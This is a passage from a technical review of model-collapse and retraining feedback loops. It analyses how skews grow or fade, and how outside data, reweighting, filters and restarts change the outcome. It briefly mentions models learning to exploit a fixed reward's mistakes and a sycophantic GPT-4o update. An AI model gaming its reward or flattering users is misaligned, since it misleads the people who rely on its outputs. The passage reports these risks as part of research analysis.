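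They tried to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks at 8% or more while users preferred aeroplanes. The table compares their design with two balanced mixtures after 20 rounds. Costs are in arbitrary units, and images of the protected classes cost more.

| Reference data | Share of mixture | Cost per round | Lowest share among protected classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% |
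| Balanced | 80% | 65,600 | 9.7% |
| Designed | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% |

The designed data and one balanced mixture both met the target, and the designed data cost two-thirds as much. However, the researchers report no results for balanced mixtures between 50% and 80%, one of which might have met the target for less than 65,600. The designed data also contained no birds, cats, deer or dogs, so the method did nothing to keep these classes from disappearing.

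The calculation assumes that a model reproduces the proportions in its training data, but GPT-2 did not, even when it trained only on balanced news. Wei and colleagues wanted to keep world news at 15% and had to aim for 40% in the linear program. World news still reached only 14%, compared with 12% for balanced reference data, and the designed data cost a third more than the more expensive of the two balanced mixtures.

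## Interventions: outside data, reweighting, filtering and restarting

Developers can intervene in a retraining loop by adding data that the model has not influenced, changing how much each example counts, filtering what enters the pool, or restarting training from older weights. An intervention can lower the slope of the response curve, so that skews fade instead of growing. It can also move the fixed point, or reduce the sampling noise that causes accidental skews. Many interventions do only one of these things, so one that reduces sampling noise may leave a systematic preference unchanged.

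### A constant fraction of outside data

Suppose a fraction α of each round's new data comes from an outside source in which the share of A is r, and the model supplies the rest. The response curve becomes

new f(x) = αr + (1 − α) f(x).

This multiplies the slope by 1 − α at every share. If the slope at an even split is 1.25, balanced outside data make that split stable only if α is above 20%. Smaller amounts still keep the losing answer from disappearing. The table shows where a loop settles under the power rule with q = 1.25 and an evenly split outside source.

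| Outside data in each round | Stable shares of A |
|---|---|
| None | 0% or 100% |
| 5% | 5% or 95% |
| 10% | 12% or 88% |
| 15% | 22% or 78% |
| 20% or more | 50% |

Outside data are less effective against an error that does not depend on A's current share. If the model always overstates A by δ, then f(x) = x + δ and the slope is 1. Any amount of outside data then gives the loop a single stable point, but the model is still off by δ/α there. An error of 2 points becomes 20 points if outside data make up a tenth of each round. Taori and Hashimoto derived the same limit, δ/α, for accumulating pools.

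Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, derive a bound that also describes the growth over time. If each model's output differs from its training data by a distance d, the accumulated difference after i rounds is at most proportional to

d × [1 − (1 − α)^i] / α.

With α = 10%, the factor multiplying d is 6.5 after ten rounds and never exceeds 10. Without outside data, the factor equals the number of rounds. This analysis reuses the original real data in every round, so the bound does not require fresh data.

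Fresh data do have an advantage, because reused data repeat the random error in the original sample. If a neutral loop replaces 1,000 answers per round and 10% of them are fresh, the share of A fluctuates around the outside share with a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. If the same 100 outside answers return every round, the loop fluctuates around the share in those 100, which could easily differ from the outside share by 5 points.

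We can also use the calculation to estimate how close web training is to runaway growth. If 24% of new web text came from models and the rest were outside data, an even split would become unstable only if the slope exceeded about 4. A constant error would grow by only about a third. Both figures hold only if the human text is free of the model's influence.

### Outside data that share the skew

A neutral loop eventually settles at the share in its outside source, however much of that source it receives. If the source is 55% A, more of it only brings the loop to 55% sooner. A loop that exaggerates can settle at a larger skew than its source has. Under the power rule with q = 1.25, a loop that takes 30% of its data from the same source settles at about 61% A, so the source's 5-point skew grows to about 11 points.

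Human data can have the same skew as a model if the people who produced the data learned from that model, as participants did in Glickman and Sharot's experiments. A company's new survey of its own users may therefore be a poor reference even if every answer is sincere. Answers from people who have not used the model, or answers collected before its release, would be safer.

Text from other companies' models is also doubtful as outside data. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, note that many large models have trained on the same sources, such as Common Crawl and Wikipedia. Their theory and language-model experiments suggest that models can learn concepts missing from their own data by training on each other's output, but can also become more alike. Suppose one neutral model gives answer A 60% of the time and another gives it 40% of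 the time, and each then trains on an equal mixture of their answers. Both move to 50%. If they start at 60% and 56%, both move to 58%, and their agreement could be mistaken for independent confirmation.

The effects of selecting one model's outputs can also spread to another model. In an image experiment in *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026), users' choices pushed one model towards warm-toned images, and a second model that learned from those curated images also produced warmer ones. Stronger curation raised the first model's reward but lowered the second's.

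### How quickly a contaminated pool recovers

The stable point of a loop may be correct but very slow to reach. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, analyse a pool that keeps all earlier data and gains both fresh real data and the latest model's output in every round. They prove that after t rounds, the distance between the model's distribution and the true one is at most proportional to

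t^(−min(p, α)),

with an extra logarithmic factor if p = α. Here α is the real fraction of each batch, and p describes how well the learner does on clean data, where its error with n examples shrinks like n^(−p). For the share of a single answer, p is 1/2.

The slope explains this result when there are two answers. Neutral copying has a slope of 1. Outside data lower it to 1 − α, so an old skew in an accumulating pool shrinks like n^(−α). If α is above one half, the old skew shrinks faster than sampling noise, which shrinks like 1/√n, so the noise sets the rate. Renlund found the same threshold for urns.

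| Real data in each round | Increase in rounds that halves the error bound |
|---|---|
| More than 50% | 4-fold |
| 20% | 32-fold |
| 10% | about 1,000-fold |
| 5% | about a million-fold |

Wang, Niu and Li also consider a real-data source that starts out biased and improves. If its bias shrinks like t^(−q), the exponent becomes min(p, q, α), so the slowest of the three processes determines the rate. If the bias never shrinks, the loop converges to the biased distribution. They conclude that early bias is reversible, which is true in their model, but the reversal may take too long to be practical. Suppose a pool has reached 60% A and the source then becomes perfectly balanced. If real data make up 10% of each later batch, the pool must grow about 1,000-fold before the skew halves.

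The theorem requires that the learner's error shrink to zero as its data grow, whatever distribution it learns from. A model that always samples at a temperature of 0.8 fails this condition because it exaggerates likely outputs however much data it has. The proof also doesn't cover ratings, filters or editing. Wang, Niu and Li acknowledge that training with the usual cross-entropy loss does not directly meet their assumptions.

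Their simulations with simple one-dimensional data broadly matched the predicted rates, including for a source whose bias fades. They also fine-tuned GPT-125M, a small language model, for 50 rounds on about a million tokens of Wikipedia text and model output per round. Diversity fell almost to zero with no real text, but with 10% real text it persisted and the model kept getting better at predicting held-out text. A model that generated images of handwritten digits also kept improving over 300 rounds if each round included some real images.

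Both of these experiments carried the weights over and trained on only the newest batch, so they only approximated an accumulating pool. Neither tracked the share of any particular trait or tested a biased source. The closest evidence on skew in a language model is the GPT-2 news experiment, in which including a random 10% of human articles in each round prevented the rise in right-leaning output.

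### The value of knowing where data came from

Real data are less useful when developers cannot tell them apart from model text. Kanabar and Gastpar (2025), in *Model non-collapse*, study this problem for distributions over a finite set of answers. They seek the *minimax* error, the lowest worst-case error that any estimation method can guarantee. The method is given the fraction α of each batch that is real, but not which examples are real.

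The main method makes a batch of n examples, of which a fraction α are real, about as useful as nα² real examples. If labels showed which examples were real, the batch would be about as useful as nα real examples. A developer who receives 10,000 unlabelled answers, 10% of them real, therefore has the equivalent of about 100 real answers instead of 1,000.

A simple correction subtracts the previous model's expected contribution from the new batch. Suppose 90% of the batch comes from a model that gave A 60% of the time, the other 10% is real data, and 59% of the whole batch is A. The model's expected contribution is 0.9 × 60% = 54 points, which leaves 5 points for the real data, so the estimated share of A in the real data is 5 / 0.1 = 50%. Dividing by 0.1 also multiplies the sampling error by ten. For 10,000 answers, the error grows from 0.5 points to 5, which is the error of a sample of 100,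 so the effective sample size is multiplied by the square of 0.1.

This subtraction removes the model's influence entirely, so the corrected estimate has a slope of zero. Moderate errors in α have little effect on the estimate. If the developer believes that 12% of the batch is real when the true figure is 10%, the estimate is 51.7%. But the developer must also know how often model-written answers in the batch are A, and users can change that share by publishing only some of the model's answers.

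Kanabar and Gastpar prove that if the real fraction stays above some constant, the lack of labels increases the error by at most a constant factor, however many rounds there are. That factor can be large, since their bounds allow it to grow like 1/α. If the real fraction falls towards zero, the factor keeps growing with each round. For example, if real data per round grow in proportion to t and model data in proportion to t², the squared error shrinks like 1/t, instead of 1/t² with labels, so after 100 rounds it is roughly 100 times larger.

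Under replacement, extra rounds do not help in the same way. With a constant batch size n and real fraction α, the worst-case squared error cannot fall below the order of 1/(nα), because each round discards the evidence from earlier ones.

Watermarks or records of origin would therefore be useful even if developers kept all the model text. Labels also allow *reweighting*, in which some examples count more than others in training. If only 5% of a batch is outside data, giving each of those examples five times the normal weight raises their effective fraction to 21%, just enough to stabilise a balanced point with a slope of 1.25. Reweighting also adds noise. In a batch of 1,000 answers, it raises the standard deviation of the share from 1.6 points to 2.0, because the 50 outside answers now carry about a fifth of the weight.

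The repair for predictive policing is another form of reweighting. It requires the probability of each observation, just as the subtraction requires the mixture.

### Larger batches and fresh starts

Larger batches, accumulated data and independent random seeds reduce noise, but they do not remove a preference or an exaggerating decoding rule. In tests by Riis on Conan Doyle's fiction, a model of three-word sequences kept 47% of the original vocabulary after 12 rounds of full replacement. Replacing only a quarter of the text in each round raised that to 86%.

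According to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, batches in a purely synthetic loop must grow faster than linearly to keep errors finite, and faster still if the estimates have a substantial bias. For example, if each round adds an error of size 1/√n in the same direction, where n is the batch size, the total stays finite only if n grows faster than the square of the round number. An error caused by a fixed temperature does not depend on n, so no batch size can keep the total finite.

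Sampling at a temperature of 1 attacks this kind of exaggeration directly. Overfitting can do so too, but it damages the model.

Restarting from the original weights removes the changes that earlier rounds left in the model but not those they left in the data, so if the training pool is already skewed, the restarted model will learn the skew again. In experiments by Roe and colleagues, restarting mostly stopped traits from growing under DPO but made little difference under imitation. A developer who restarts the model should also return to the original reference model.

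### Filters with a fixed standard

A filter changes the response curve by admitting some items more readily than others. Franchini gives an example in which x is the share of wrong items in a growing memory, and each new candidate is wrong with probability

p = 0.08 + 0.75x.

Without a filter, the error share settles at 32%. Suppose a filter accepts 20% of wrong candidates and 90% of right ones. The share of wrong items among those it admits is then

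f(x) = 0.2p / [0.2p + 0.9(1 − p)],

and the error share settles at about 2%. The long-run share falls further than the filter's accuracy alone would suggest, because fewer errors in the pool also lead to fewer wrong candidates. The slope at the fixed point drops from 0.75 to about 0.20, so later disturbances fade much sooner.

Even a weak filter lowers the error share. If it accepts 80% of wrong candidates and 90% of right ones, the error share settles at 23%. Only the ratio of the two acceptance rates matters for the error share, so a filter that accepts 10% of wrong candidates and 45% of right ones gives the same error share as one that accepts 20% and 90%, but keeps half as many right candidates.

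In practice, a filter selects data by its own standard of correctness. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a linear model that repeatedly generates data, discards points too far from a fixed verifier's predictions, and retrains on the rest. Filtering reduces noise, so the first few rounds can bring the trained model closer to the truth even if the verifier is slightly biased.

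Over many rounds, with growing batches, the trained model converges to the verifier's preferred model. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but does not change the endpoint. On the response curve, the filter lowers the slope below 1 and moves the fixed point to the verifier's standard. If that standard is biased, the early improvement stops and may reverse.

Yi and colleagues tested this with a model that draws handwritten digits, starting from 500 real images. In each of 40 rounds, a classifier kept the 10% of generated images that looked most real. The resulting model scored 21.2 on a standard measure of distance from real images, compared with 17.6 for a model trained on 60,000 real images. But the classifier had also been trained on 60,000 real images, so it brought outside information into the loop. With classifiers trained on less data, the model stopped improving early or got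 worse.

If the classifier had kept the best images overall, it would also have skewed the data toward digits that are easier to draw convincingly. The researchers therefore selected the best 10% of each digit separately. This remedy works only for categories that developers know about and can label.

A test on news summaries gave similar results. SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, wrote summaries for 15 rounds, and each round kept the 12.5% that best matched human-written ones. Scores rose and then levelled off, while the unfiltered loop showed no clear improvement. This filter compared every summary with a correct answer, which most developers could not do for open-ended text.

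### Typical text and good text

Riis separates two ways of choosing what to publish. *Descriptive* publication reproduces what is already typical, without checking quality. *Normative* publication favours text that meets a standard such as correctness or novelty. The theorem concerns models that predict each word from the previous n − 1 words, and it applies when the record is so large that sampling noise is negligible.

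Under descriptive publication, every fixed point is *n-shallow*, meaning that looking back further than n − 1 words does not improve prediction. Suppose a text repeats the pattern 0011, and a model uses only the previous symbol to predict the next. After either symbol, 0 and 1 are equally likely, so the model generates a random sequence. Each pair of neighbouring symbols is as common as before, but the longer pattern has disappeared.

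Planning ahead does not help if the agents still publish whatever is typical (the descriptive rule). Normative publication, which gives more weight to text that follows the pattern, can preserve the pattern. Riis proves that some structure beyond the model's window then survives at the fixed point, and derives an upper limit on how much. In a matched simulation over 40 rounds, this structure fell almost to zero under the descriptive rule and levelled off above zero under the normative one.

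The normative result follows partly from its conditions, since the theorem covers only standards that require structure the short-window model cannot produce. The theorem also assumes soft rules, which give weaker text less weight instead of excluding it. With a hard cut-off, a tiny change in the data can change which text is kept, so the loop may not settle.

A normative filter, such as a test of correctness, does not necessarily keep the shares of different answers balanced. If answers A and B are both correct, the test passes them equally, and the rest of the loop determines their shares. For example, when Ren and colleagues used a program to check their models' rules, the check reduced errors but not the planted bias. A filter for polish can be worse because it may favor the model's usual style.

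Filters can also remove useful material. Riis observes that a record containing only finished proofs or working code makes good results easier to imitate, but leaves out the failed attempts that could teach a later model how to search. In a test on Conan Doyle's fiction, a filter that checked five words ahead to avoid dead ends kept the model from running out of familiar word sequences, but made the text more repetitive.

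### A filter trained inside the loop

The calculations so far assume that the filter stays fixed. If developers retrain it on the pool it protects, errors in the pool can make it accept more errors. Suppose that in Franchini's example the filter accepts wrong candidates with probability 0.2 + 0.7x and right ones with probability 0.9 − 0.7x. These are the original filter's probabilities when the pool is clean (x = 0), and they swap when the pool contains only errors (x = 1).

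This loop has stable error shares at about 3% and 91%, and an unstable point at 62%. If the pool starts at 32% errors, the filter lowers the share to about 3%, almost as low as a fixed filter would. If the pool starts at 70%, errors rise to 91%, although they would have fallen to 32% without any filter. The acceptance rates are invented, but the example shows how a filter that works well in ordinary tests can add a second stable point.

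Freezing the filter avoids this problem, but a model trained for long enough against a fixed reward can learn to exploit the reward's mistakes, as in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues. Developers could instead update the filter with fresh judgements from people outside the loop, or use checks such as running code. Judgements from the model's own users may not be independent enough, as in OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

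Falahati and colleagues propose combining several judges with different preferences, which can preserve more variety than a single reward does. But if all the judges learned from the same skewed data, combining them does not supply the information missing from that data.

### The cost of waiting

Early corrections take less data because the pool is smaller. If a pool of 100,000 items is 60% A and the rest B, adding 20,000 Bs restores an even split. In a pool of 10 million with the same shares, it takes 2 million.

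Halving the skew in the smaller pool takes 100,000 new items if they are evenly split, but about 9,000 if they are all B. Adding only B items requires a reliable label for each item and a clear decision that an even split is the right target.

If the loop amplifies skews, a later correction needs even more items. With a slope of 1.25, a small skew in an accumulating pool of n items grows like n^0.25, so the number of items needed to correct it grows like n^1.25. A skew of 10 points in a pool of 10 million would have been about 3 points when the pool held 100,000, and about 6,300 Bs would have corrected it then.

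Developers who have labels can also rebalance a pool by reweighting it, without collecting more data. In a pool that is 60% A, giving each A two-thirds of the weight of each B makes the two groups count equally. None of these one-time corrections changes the response curve, so if its slope at an even split is above 1, chance or a slight preference will eventually start a new skew, although that may take a very long time in a large pool. Wei and colleagues instead propose steering the loop through the composition of its reference data, which moves the fixed point.

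Old data also delay the benefit of a new filter. Suppose developers add Franchini's filter, which accepts 20% of errors and 90% of correct items, only after the error share has reached 32%. The pool must grow nearly sixfold before errors fall to 10%, and about 22-fold before they fall to 5%. If the developers also run the existing items through the filter, it removes a third of the pool and the error share drops to about 9% at once.

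Under replacement, old data disappear quickly, but delaying an intervention can still matter if the share crosses into another basin of attraction in the meantime. This happened in the earlier example, where the biased filter was removed one round too late.

### Comparing the interventions

| Intervention | Effect on the loop | Main cost or risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside data in every round | Multiplies the slope by 1 − α and pulls the fixed point towards the outside share | Independent data are expensive and may share the skew | Convergence theorems; small language and image models |
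| More weight on outside data | Same as a larger α | More noise; needs labels of origin | Calculation; minimax theory on the value of labels |
| Correcting for the model's influence | Can lower the slope to zero | More noise; needs known probabilities or mixtures | Theory; policing simulations |
| Keeping all earlier data | Reduces noise and slows change, with the same fixed points | Storage and computing; preserves old skews | Theory; small language and image models |
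| Larger batches and independent seeds | Reduce noise only | More computing for larger batches; seeds cost little | Theory; small language models |
| Sampling at a temperature of 1 | Removes exaggeration caused by a lower temperature | Less predictable answers; does not remove learned biases | Theory; limited experiments |
| Filter with a fixed standard | Can lower the slope and moves the fixed point towards the filter's standard | Discards data; passes on the filter's bias | Theory; digit images and news summaries |
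| Filter retrained on the pool | May raise the slope and create a second stable point | Can approve the errors it should remove | Illustrative calculation only |
| Restarting from original weights | Removes changes stored in the model | Repeated training; leaves the data unchanged | Helped under DPO; mixed results elsewhere |
| Choosing the reference data | Moves the fixed point | Developers must know what to protect | Simulated users; weak results for text |
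| Rebalancing the pool once | Changes the current share, not the curve | Cost of new data grows with the pool | Calculation |
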